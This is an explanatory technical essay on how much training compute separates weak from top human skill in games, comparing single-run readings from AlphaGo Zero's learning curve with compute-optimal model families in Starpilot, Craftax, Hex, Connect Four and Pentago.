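# Measuring the human skill range in training compute: one training run or a family of compute-optimal models

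## What compute width measures and the two ways to read it

The compute width of the human skill range is the factor, counted in powers of ten, by which training compute must grow to take an AI system from the level of a weak human to that of the best human in some domain. Forecasters care about it because it bears on how long AI systems will spend near human ability. A developer whose system matches a mediocre professional needs only a little more compute to match the best one if the range is narrow, but may face years of further scaling if it is wide. Much of the evidence comes from board games, where humans and programs can play each other for ratings, and Go seems to yield two very different estimates.

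AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind unveiled in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without data from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that three hours into training it chased captures much as a human beginner does. After 36 hours, or twelve times as much training, it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go programs as a whole took more than thirty years to cover the same range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a page from the research project AI Impacts, dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and play above the best human to 2017. The early date is uncertain because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, which left Grace to rely on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki.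 Even an error of ten years would leave the span far longer than AlphaGo Zero's day and a half.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the fast crossing as evidence in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI capability would rise abruptly or gradually. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on specialised components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky also stressed that it needed only three days of self-play where humans had needed centuries, and that within two calendar years Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them. No AI improved its own design along the way, though such self-improvement had been central to Yudkowsky's original case for a sudden rise.

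AI Impacts drew nearly the opposite lesson from the slow crossing. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, observed that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better humans, and backgammon programs spent about two. (AI Impacts' later page, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), gives 49 years for chess.) Grace reasoned that if narrow programs cross the range slowly, general AI will probably also take a while to get from minimum-wage competence to the competence of an AI researcher. Grace also gave reasons why it might not, such as that hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, while better algorithms or more data may drive progress in general AI.

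These arguments use different measures of time. AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours are the training time of one network, with one algorithm on one set of machines, so only the amount of training grew. Over the thirty years, the hardware, algorithms, budgets and number of people interested all changed. Many of the earlier programs relied on hand-written rules and features, so they have little or no training compute to compare. Yudkowsky's two years are also calendar time, but they start just short of professional play, while Grace starts with beginners. That difference alone explains part of the gap between two years and thirty.

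None of these figures is a compute width. Converting calendar years into a compute width requires knowing how much training compute grew over the period and how much compute better algorithms saved. The usual measure combining the two is effective compute, the compute an older method would need for the same result.

### Compute, skill and the width between two levels

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. The research group Epoch AI counts it in floating point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the group often has to estimate this number because developers do not report it. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* reports that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a hundred times the compute is 2 OOMs and three times is about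 half an OOM.

For skill, the common yardstick in games is the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings have meaning. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(-0.5)), which is 0.76, the case that the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) course notes work through. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, puts it. (Anyone who recomputes AlphaGo Zero's ratings should know that the formula Silver and colleagues print has the natural exponential where the 10 should be. With that version a 200-point lead would give 62%, but they themselves give 75%.)

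Under Elo, one player's odds of beating a third are its odds against a second player multiplied by the second player's odds against the third. Grace uses this to estimate when Go programs became superhuman. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the generation of the program that had defeated the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. So if the May version would have won more than 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half.

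The same property explains why it makes sense to count compute in OOMs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) collects results from several board games in which Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If Elo rises *s* points per OOM, a player with *k* times its opponent's training compute has winning odds of *k* to the power *s*/400. At 400 points per OOM, a player with twice the compute has odds of 2 to 1, whether the players are weak or strong. Equal ratios of compute therefore produce equal gains in skill, at least where the relationship stays linear.

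The compute width between two levels of skill is then

$$W = \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{\text{top}}}{C_{\text{bottom}}}\right)$$

where C_bottom is the training compute at which the AI system matches the weaker human and C_top the compute at which it matches the stronger one. On a straight line this is just the Elo gap divided by *s*.

### One learning curve or many finished models

The formula doesn't specify which AI system the two compute figures belong to. They can come from the same network at two points in its training. Developers usually save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. AlphaGo Zero's training produced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so a run of 700,000 steps produced about 700. Plotting each checkpoint's skill rating against the compute used up to that point gives a learning curve. The single-run width is the compute width between two points on this curve.

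The figures can also come from two different networks, each trained for its own compute budget. This requires a model family, which is a set of models trained by the same method at different sizes and for different lengths of time. With a fixed budget, a bigger network trains on fewer examples because each one takes more compute. The split between network size and number of examples that gives the most skill is called compute-optimal. The term comes from work on language models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the compute used to train Gopher, a large DeepMind model, would have produced a better model if the network had been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model built to test this prediction, outperformed Gopher.

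The compute frontier is the best skill the family reaches at each compute budget. The family width is the compute width between two points on that frontier. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) drew frontiers for the board game Hex from about 200 models, the smallest a single neuron, by taking the highest rating at each level of compute. Jones included checkpoints from unfinished runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version, rating only the final agent of each run.

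The two readings of compute width can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a large network with 1,000 units of compute and rates its checkpoints during training. The developer also trains a series of smaller networks, each the best size for its own compute budget.

| Skill level | Compute spent when the large run gets there | Smallest budget that gets there with a model of its own |
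|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1,000 Elo) | 50 | 1 |
| Strong amateur (2,000 Elo) | 200 | 30 |
| Champion (3,000 Elo) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Width, beginner to champion | log10(1,000/50) = 1.3 OOMs | log10(1,000/1) = 3.0 OOMs |

The champion is the same network in both columns, so the widths differ only because of the compute used to reach beginner level. By that point the large run had used 50 times as much compute as a beginner-level player needs, because a large network takes more compute to train from the first game on. Those 1.7 OOMs are the run's excess compute at beginner level. Both widths are correct. The 1.3 is for someone who is watching the large run at beginner level and wants to know how much longer it must go on, while the 3.0 is for a developer who has just finished a beginner-level model and wants to know how much bigger the budget for a champion must be.

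Real data for both columns are scarce. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a single-run width from AlphaGo Zero's learning curve. It warns that such estimates can make progress look misleadingly fast, and notes the lack of figures comparing separate compute-optimal runs.

### What to settle before taking either reading

Much apparent disagreement about widths comes from choices unrelated to single runs or families, most obviously the choice of the two human levels. The width of "the human range" is close to meaningless unless both levels are named. Human Go ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, up to 9 dan professional, and Grace notes that the ranks near the top seem to lie closer together. In chess, the AI Impacts range goes from about 800 Elo to the record of 2,882. Starting instead at 2,400, already the level of a very strong player, leaves 482 of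 those 2,082 points and, on a straight frontier, cuts the width by more than three quarters.

The measured width also depends on the rating scale. In principle, we could measure a width without ratings by finding the system that wins half its games against the beginner and the one that wins half against the champion, then comparing their compute. But nobody arranges hundreds of games between human beginners and half-trained networks, so we have to rely on ratings. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't affect the width, because it cancels in the difference, but stretching the scale does. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculations because otherwise, they say, self-play would have made the programs' ratings unrealistically high. If a scale is accurate for beginners but inflated at higher levels, a run will seem to reach champion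 level too early, and its measured width will be too small.

Even on a well-anchored scale, an Elo gap may not mean quite the same thing for people and machines. Berg compared about 2.1 million games between humans with nearly 100,000 between top chess engines, and found that the weaker player did somewhat better than the Elo formula predicts in the human games, while the stronger player did in the engine games. Jones points out a deeper limit. Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the ratings carry no information in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Comparing ratings from different papers is riskier still. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes experiments on full-size Go, offers its Elo scores only as supplementary information, on the ground that cross-paper comparison requires identical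 tournaments. It is safest to take both ends of a width from one rating pool.

Search during play can raise a program's rating substantially without any more training. AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves by a tree search, which uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. In a tournament at five seconds a move, the final network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. Both ratings come from the same training run, yet they differ by 2,130 points. Without search the program ranks just below AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version (3,144), and with search it ranks far above AlphaGo Lee (3,739). In Hex, Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more compute at play. If we allow search at the champion end of the range but not at the beginner end, we credit training with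 skill that came from search, and the measured width shrinks. AlphaGo Zero's learning curves, measured at 0.4 seconds a move, are also not directly comparable with the ratings from the five-second tournament.

The last choice is what to count as training compute. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run learned from 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 billion positions. To produce them, it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations for each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, that comes to about 1.6 trillion evaluations by the network. Even if learning from a position takes several times as much compute as evaluating one, self-play used well over 99% of the total. It seems right to include self-play, since without those games the network would have had nothing to learn from. The European Union's guidelines for general-purpose models also count the compute used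 to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

For the width, though, counting compute consistently matters more than counting all of it. Anything that multiplies both compute figures by the same factor cancels out of the ratio, so leaving out self-play at both ends would change the width little as long as its share of the total stayed steady. Adding a fixed amount to both figures does change the ratio. For example, Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with a network from a preliminary run, and that run's compute could fairly count toward the total. Adding 10 units of such preparation to both ends of the 3.0-OOM width in the table lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 92, a width of just under 2 OOM.

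## Reading the width from one training run: AlphaGo Zero

Anyone with a run's learning curve and two human levels on the same rating scale can read off a single-run width. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the two human levels, such as the thousandth-best player in the world and the best.
2. Find the rating of each on the Elo scale of the run's checkpoints.
3. Read off the learning curve when the run reaches each rating.
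4. Convert the two times into compute spent since training began.
5. Divide the larger figure by the smaller and take the base-10 logarithm.

If the same machines work at the same intensity throughout, compute is proportional to time and the fourth step changes nothing:

$$W_{\text{run}} \approx \log_{10}\left(\frac{t_{\text{top}}}{t_{\text{bottom}}}\right)$$

Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaGo Zero's rating against hours rather than compute, so a reading of their graph depends on this approximation.

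### DeepMind's two runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time. The three-day run used a network of 20 residual blocks, each a pair of layers with a shortcut around them. In each iteration, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 search simulations per move. Meanwhile, DeepMind trained the newest network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best network and replaced it in self-play if it won more than 55%.

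The 40-day run used the same method with twice as many blocks.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Mini-batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Self-play compute (estimate) | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Rating at the end | about 4,500 (0.4 seconds a move) | 5,185 (5 seconds a move) |

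The compute estimates multiply the number of games by moves per game, simulations per move and FLOP per network evaluation. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves per game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives 16.8 billion FLOP per evaluation for a 20-block network and 33.4 billion for a 40-block one, measured on KataGo, an open-source Go program whose networks have similar dimensions. The 4,500 figure also comes from that paper, which took it from the published learning curve. The estimate for the 40-day run is consistent with Epoch AI's count of more than 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero.

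### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, writing on the Redwood Research blog in June 2025, measured the width from the three-day run. He set the bottom of the range at 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, and the top at 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. The run reached these ratings at about hour 15 and hour 40, so the width is log10(40/15), or 0.43 OOM.

To estimate how much human skill corresponds to one OOM of training compute, Greenblatt put the gap between the two levels at about 1.9 standard deviations, assuming 100,000 to 1 million Go players. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If skill is normally distributed among 100,000 players, the thousandth-best is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best about 4.3, a gap of 1.9 when calculated from the unrounded values. With a million players, the gap is 1.7. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives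 about 4.5 standard deviations per OOM, which Greenblatt reports as "closer to 4". In Elo, the gap is 1,600 points over 0.43 OOM, or roughly 3,700 points per OOM.

AlphaGo Zero covered 1.9 standard deviations in 0.43 OOM, which is very fast compared with Greenblatt's other evidence. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. Greenblatt's overall estimate for AI is about 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. At that rate, 1.9 standard deviations would take about 1.6 OOMs.

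Greenblatt doesn't rely heavily on the Go figure. The post gives a range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM for AlphaGo Zero and says the crossing times come from eyeballing the curve. It lists the lack of separate compute-optimal runs, the shrinking learning rate and a network of the wrong size as reasons for caution. Go programs also historically moved through the human range more slowly than 4 standard deviations per OOM would imply.

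Greenblatt's eyeballing seems fine. A straight line between the two points gives a rating of 3,744 at hour 36, when AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, whose tournament rating was 3,739. The agreement is partly luck, since AlphaGo Lee's rating depends on the chart. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program, shows AlphaGo Lee at about 3,500 on the learning curve of the 40-day run and at about 3,700 on a bar chart of final ratings. But even a 240-point error would equal only about four hours of training at the rate the three-day run was then improving.

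I'd be much more careful with the rate of 3,700 Elo per OOM.

The run covered less than half an OOM of compute between the two levels, so it never gained 3,700 points from a tenfold increase in compute. From hour 40 to the end, it gained about 500 points in 0.26 OOM, or roughly 2,000 per OOM. The 40-day run used about 12 times the compute of the three-day run and finished at most 700 points higher. Part of that difference came from the longer thinking time in the final tournament.

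### Moving the two levels

The width depends far more on the bottom level than on the top.

| Bottom | Top | Ratio of hours | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 15 (2,400 Elo) | Hour 40 (4,000 Elo) | 2.7 | 0.43 OOM |
| Hour 15 (2,400 Elo) | Hour 36 (passes AlphaGo Lee) | 2.4 | 0.38 OOM |
| Hour 3 (plays like a beginner) | Hour 36 (passes AlphaGo Lee) | 12 | 1.08 OOMs |
| Hour 3 (plays like a beginner) | Hour 40 (4,000 Elo) | 13.3 | 1.12 OOMs |

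Using AlphaGo Lee's level instead of 4,000 Elo as the upper endpoint barely changes the width. Starting from a beginner instead of the thousandth-best human more than doubles it, because the stretch from hour 3 to hour 15 alone is 0.70 OOM. Most of Go's single-run width therefore lies below Greenblatt's starting level.

The evidence is weakest at the beginner end. Silver and colleagues based the comparison with a beginner on the style of a game from hour 3, not on matches against human beginners. Style is a poor guide to strength because AlphaGo Zero learned things in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. The paper also describes a game from hour 19 as showing the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. That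 sounds like a competent amateur, yet by Greenblatt's reading the program had matched the thousandth-best human four hours earlier. If the style at hour 3 similarly understates the program's strength, the program reached beginner level before hour 3 and the full width is more than 1.1 OOMs.

Small errors in time also matter more near the start. An error of Δt hours at hour t changes the width by about 0.43 × Δt/t OOM. Moving the top from hour 36 to hour 37 adds 0.01 OOM, while moving the bottom from hour 3 to hour 2 adds 0.18. The run produced a checkpoint about every six minutes, so checkpoint spacing isn't the problem.

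### Whether hours track compute

DeepMind did not publish the number of machines that generated the self-play games, so *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), Facebook's reimplementation of DeepMind's method, describes AlphaGo Zero's total compute as unknown. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* infers the number of machines from the games. At 211 moves each, 4.9 million games come to about a billion moves. One machine taking 0.4 seconds a move could make 648,000 moves in three days, so playing all the games in that time would take about 1,595 machines, each with four of Google's TPU chips.

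This is an average over three days, but calculating a width from training hours assumes that the number stayed constant. If DeepMind had doubled the machines at hour 20, the compute used by hour 40 would be four times the compute used by hour 15, and Greenblatt's width would be 0.60 OOM instead of 0.43.

The 40-day run gives some support for assuming that compute per hour stayed constant during training. It produced about 30,000 games an hour against 68,000 in the three-day run, but each evaluation took twice as much compute. If games were equally long and the number of simulations was the same, compute per hour differed by only about 11% between the runs. We would expect this if DeepMind gave both runs a similar, fixed set of machines, though similar averages can't rule out changes during a run.

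Other complications mostly cancel out. The 400-game tests of 700 checkpoints add 280,000 games, about 6% on top of self-play, spread evenly over the run. Idle machines might be a bigger issue. When Tian and colleagues stopped making their machines wait for each new network to pass its test, self-play ran more than five times faster on their hardware. AlphaGo Zero may also have lost time to waiting, but this affects the width only if the share of time lost changed during the run.

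Counting games instead of hours would probably be worse. The experiment allowed games of up to 722 moves, and games end sooner when programs resign lost positions, so the compute per game can change as the program learns. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, uses a better measure. It counts the network evaluations made in self-play and weights each by the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which roughly measures the compute it takes. Plotting the learning curve against this count gives a width without assumptions about the hardware.

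### Inflated ratings

AlphaGo Zero's learning curve relies heavily on games between successive versions of the program, and ratings from such games tend to drift upwards. Tian and colleagues explain that a version rated only against its predecessor gains points by beating it, regardless of how it would do against older versions. The drift also depends on the number of comparisons in the chain. Their final ratings were higher when they rated a model every 25,000 mini-batches than when they rated one every 50,000. When they instead rated the models from games between all pairs, they found a loss of strength between mini-batches 300,000 and 400,000 that the chain of ratings had hidden.

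Luck can add to the drift. In a 400-game test, a checkpoint as good as the current best network has about a 2% chance of winning more than 55%. If AlphaGo Zero had stopped improving, about 14 of 700 checkpoints would still have passed. Each would have seemed at least 35 points stronger than the network it replaced, so a rating based only on these tests would have risen by about 500 points.

The usual remedy is to include outside opponents. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero against baseline programs whose ratings they had already published. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) rated AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in pools that each included a baseline program with its rating fixed at a publicly available value. Leela Zero, a public project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, rated each network only against the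 previous best. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), Leela Zero's ratings are known to be inflated, although tests against fixed opponents confirm that it improved.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, which limits how large the inflation can be. Their ratings of about 4,500 and 3,739 imply that AlphaGo Zero should win 98.8% of games, which gives a 29% chance of a sweep. If the true gap were less than 600 points, that chance would be under 5%. So the curve probably overstates the gap by no more than about 160 points, assuming the gap is similar at the match's much longer time controls.

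Placing AlphaGo Lee on the human rating scale is harder. Its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of 240 points, but that result is consistent with anything from a 28% to a 99% chance of winning each game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows how much a rating estimate can depend on the choice of reference player. It put one AlphaZero player at 3,174 on the human scale (a top-300 player) using the program GnuGo as the reference, and at 3,419 (a top-100 player) or 3,813 (nearly the best in the world) using two settings of the program Pachi.

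The curve flattens soon after hour 40, so underestimating the top level changes the width more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the level Greenblatt intended is really 3,800 on the run's scale, the run reached it at about hour 37 and the width falls to 0.39 OOM. If it is 4,200, the run reached it at about hour 53 and the width rises to 0.55 OOM.

Matches against fixed opponents of known human strength would avoid the rating scale. Tian and colleagues tracked their run's win rates against two programs, one at roughly advanced amateur level and the other at the level of a typical professional. The compute width between those levels is the ratio between the amounts of compute the run had used when it started to win half its games against each program. The win rates fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, even after the team lowered the learning rate, so finding those two points would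 require averaging over many checkpoints.

### What search adds

AlphaGo Zero's learning curve measures play with search, which added more than 2,000 rating points to the finished 40-block network. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) puts top human professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. Without search, even the 40-day run reached only 3,055, well below the best humans, so the width up to their level can't be measured from this run. Greenblatt guesses that progress without search might be closer to 1 standard deviation per OOM. The 1.9 standard deviations would then take about 1.9 OOMs, more than four times the width with search.

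Smaller changes in search have smaller effects. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares KataGo networks of different strengths and finds that each gains Elo roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of search, with similar gains for weak and strong networks. For ELF OpenGo, Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search added about 200 points. If the same holds for AlphaGo Zero, halving the search in its rated games to 800 simulations would lower the whole curve by 200 points. The run would then reach 2,400 at about hour 18 and 4,000 at about hour 53, a width of 0.47 OOM. With 100 simulations the curve would drop by 800 points and the run would end at about 3,700, never reaching 4,000. (Self-play would still use 1,600 simulations in both cases.)

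Subtracting 200 Elo points from every checkpoint increases the width because the weaker player reaches the top level on the later, flatter part of the curve. If Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, the subtraction would delay both crossings by the same factor and leave the width unchanged.

It isn't obvious how much search a program should use when it is compared with people. Human players also look ahead, and each player had two hours in the Lee Sedol match, while AlphaGo Zero's learning curve is based on play at 0.4 seconds a move. With enough search, a program can cross the upper human range without any further training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that one KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search, with a rating of about 2,738, and becomes superhuman beyond 128 simulations a move.

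A run that uses no search even in training would give the cleanest search-free reading. Liu and Wang trained such a program, QZero, for five months on seven graphics cards. It reached the rank of 5-dan on an online Go server, which they equate to 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. It was still improving steadily but had not reached 2,400 Elo, where Greenblatt's range begins.

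## Reading the width from models trained at separate compute budgets

Measuring a family width takes far more training than reading one learning curve, because the developer has to find the best model for each of several budgets before comparing the budgets with each other. The standard procedure comes from the Chinchilla work on language models. Researchers call it the isoFLOP method because it compares models trained with equal amounts of compute. For a human range it has seven steps:

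1. Fix several compute budgets, spaced evenly in powers of ten.
2. Find good training settings for each budget, above all the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each update).
3. Train networks of several sizes at each budget, giving the smaller ones more examples.
4. Rate the finished models in a single pool.
5. For each budget, plot rating against the logarithm of network size and fit a parabola. Its peak gives the best size and the skill at that size.
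6. Fit a straight line to the peak ratings against the logarithm of compute. Its slope *s* is the gain in Elo per OOM.
7. Place the two human levels on the same rating scale and divide the gap between them by the slope.

The division works only if the line is straight across the whole human range. If it bends, reading the two compute figures directly off the frontier is better.

### Starpilot and Craftax

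Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the first six steps in two video games. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in Craftax the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Both games generate new levels automatically. The agents learned with A2C, an algorithm that trains a network to choose actions and predict future reward. These agents don't search ahead, so nobody has to decide how much search to allow.

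Neither game has an opponent, which makes Elo ratings less straightforward. The team set aside 1,024 game instances, ran every agent on all of them, and treated each instance as a match between every pair of agents. The agent with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as half a win each. A randomly acting agent had a rating of zero. For Craftax, a straight line fit the Elo ratings but didn't fit the average game scores at all.

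To find good settings, the team tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four network sizes, at each of seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP. They then fitted power laws to the best settings. The best batch size, for example, grew as compute to the power 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax. As a test, they fitted the laws to budgets up to 10^16 FLOP and used them to choose settings at 10^17. The chosen settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings they found. In Craftax the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

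They trained between 4 and 11 network sizes at each of six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP. They repeated each configuration with ten seeds, which are starting values for the random choices in training, for a total of 390 runs in Starpilot and 560 in Craftax. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run, and only the final agent entered the league, so each agent there was a finished model for its budget. The best network size, measured in FLOP per frame of the game, grew with compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. At ten times the budget, the best network therefore uses about 2.7 times as much compute per frame and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames.

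The peak ratings gave these two lines, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP:

$$\text{Starpilot: } R = 240.97 \log_{10} C - 3186 \qquad \text{Craftax: } R = 223.86 \log_{10} C - 1987$$

A human range of 500 Elo points would be 2.1 OOMs wide in Starpilot and 2.2 in Craftax.

The team fitted these lines only to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and kept the higher budgets for testing them.

| | Rating from the line | Measured rating | Error of the line |
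|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | 41 too high |
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | 45 too low |
| Starpilot, 10^19 FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | 80 too high |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | 81 too high |

An error of 80 points is modest in terms of games, since an agent as strong as the line implies would beat the real one 61% of the time. It looks larger in terms of compute. The Starpilot agents trained with 10^19 FLOP were only as good as the line implies for 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so anyone using the line would underestimate the compute needed for that level of skill by a third of an OOM. In Craftax, they would underestimate it by 0.36 OOM.

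The measured gain between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP was 202 points in Starpilot and 98 in Craftax. These figures slightly understate the gain, because at 10^19 the team trained only the network size their size law recommended. Using the recommended size at 10^18 as well gives gains of 210 and 123, so Craftax still fell well short of the fitted line's 224 points per OOM. A ceiling is probably not the reason, since the largest agents scored 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark, where the best earlier published result was 20.6%. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because the Craftax rating at 10^18 lay above the line. From the line's value at 10^17 to the measured rating at 10^19, the gain averaged about 184 points per OOM. If that is the better slope, every width in Craftax is 22% larger than the fitted line implies.

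The Craftax line also doesn't show that, over a stretch at low compute, the best network size shrank as the budget grew. The larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were replacing one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, and then learned to reach the dungeon on the next level, which gives more reward. Fighting is optional on the first level, so they stopped doing it. An agent that replaces a skill doesn't need a bigger network, and a smaller network can train on more frames with the same compute. This led the team to doubt that every game has a scaling law. A width is most likely to be wrong if the weaker human level falls in such a stretch, because a line fitted at higher budgets then gives a poor estimate of the compute at the bottom of the range.

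This method takes a lot of compute. Together, the Starpilot runs of up to 10^18 FLOP each used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, 80 times as much as the largest run. Tuning took even more. At 10^17 FLOP alone, 196 combinations of settings and network size with five seeds each add up to about 10^20 FLOP.

### Taking the upper envelope of many runs

A variant that needs less total compute saves checkpoints from runs of many sizes and takes the highest rating at each level of compute, which gives the upper envelope of the learning curves. Each run supplies points at many budgets, so there is no need to train separate models for each budget. However, a checkpoint can be weaker than a model finished at the same compute, since its learning rate may not have decayed yet.

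Jones used this method for Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. About 200 training runs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards and produced 2,800 checkpoints. Jones saved the checkpoints at evenly spaced points in the logarithm of compute, with 21 in a run that used its full budget, then played each one against the others on its board size, 1,024 games per pair. To fix the rating scale, Jones also had the best networks play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating to zero.

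Each learning curve in Hex is an S-shape that starts at random play, climbs, and levels off at a height that depends on the network. The envelope is flat at random play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. Along that line, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 points, or 510 in the fitted model.

Jones also rated the checkpoints from games against a single top network and got a steeper slope, 600. The distance between random and perfect play grew too. On the 9×9 board, the fitted models put it at 1,860 points in the first pool and 2,150 in the second. Dividing each distance by its own pool's slope gives the same width, 3.6 OOMs. Stretching the rating scale therefore doesn't affect the width as long as the distance and the slope come from the same pool. Dividing the first pool's 1,860 points by the second pool's slope of 600 would give only 3.1 OOMs, about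 15% too small.

Those 3.6 OOMs are also an upper limit on the human range for this family of networks, because nobody plays better than perfectly and even a beginner should beat random play. The same calculation gives 2.6 OOMs on a 7×7 board, so the size of a game can limit the width of its human range regardless of its players' skill.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) built similar envelopes for Connect Four and for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They used networks with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons and trained each configuration with six seeds. The rating pools contained 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. In both games, the envelope rose in a straight line until the agents played almost perfectly.

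They report an exponent α instead of an Elo slope. A player's strength grows with its training compute as C^α, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with *k* times the compute has odds of *k* to the power α. On an Elo slope of *s* the same odds are *k* to the power *s*/400, which gives the conversion

$$s = 400\,\alpha$$

The exponent was 0.55 in both games, which means 220 Elo per order of magnitude of training compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute has winning odds of 2^0.55, or about 1.5 to 1. In Hex, the same advantage gives odds of about 2.4 to 1.

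Strength also grew with network size when training time was no constraint, with exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent gives the rate at which the best size grows with compute, about 0.63. The sizes of the networks on the envelope matched this closely. (Neumann and Gros also extend this law to AlphaGo Zero, whose network falls far below it.)

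The table gives the width of a 1,000-point Elo range at each slope. It includes Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, for which Neumann and Gros found a smaller exponent after some trouble with training.

| Game | Models rated | Exponent | Elo per OOM | Width of a 1,000-point range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Checkpoints | 1.28 | 510 | 2.0 OOMs |
| Starpilot | Finished models | 0.60 | 241 | 4.1 OOMs |
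| Craftax | Finished models | 0.56 | 224 | 4.5 OOMs |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Checkpoints | 0.55 | 220 | 4.5 OOMs |
| Oware | Checkpoints | 0.37 | 148 | 6.8 OOMs |

Four of the six games have slopes between 220 and 241 despite being very different, but we shouldn't make much of this agreement. Points in a league of Starpilot agents needn't mean the same as points in Connect Four, and the Hex slope is more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, but they suggest that the cause could be the game itself or that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. They also attach more weight to the existence of a power law than to the value of its exponent, which better settings might change.

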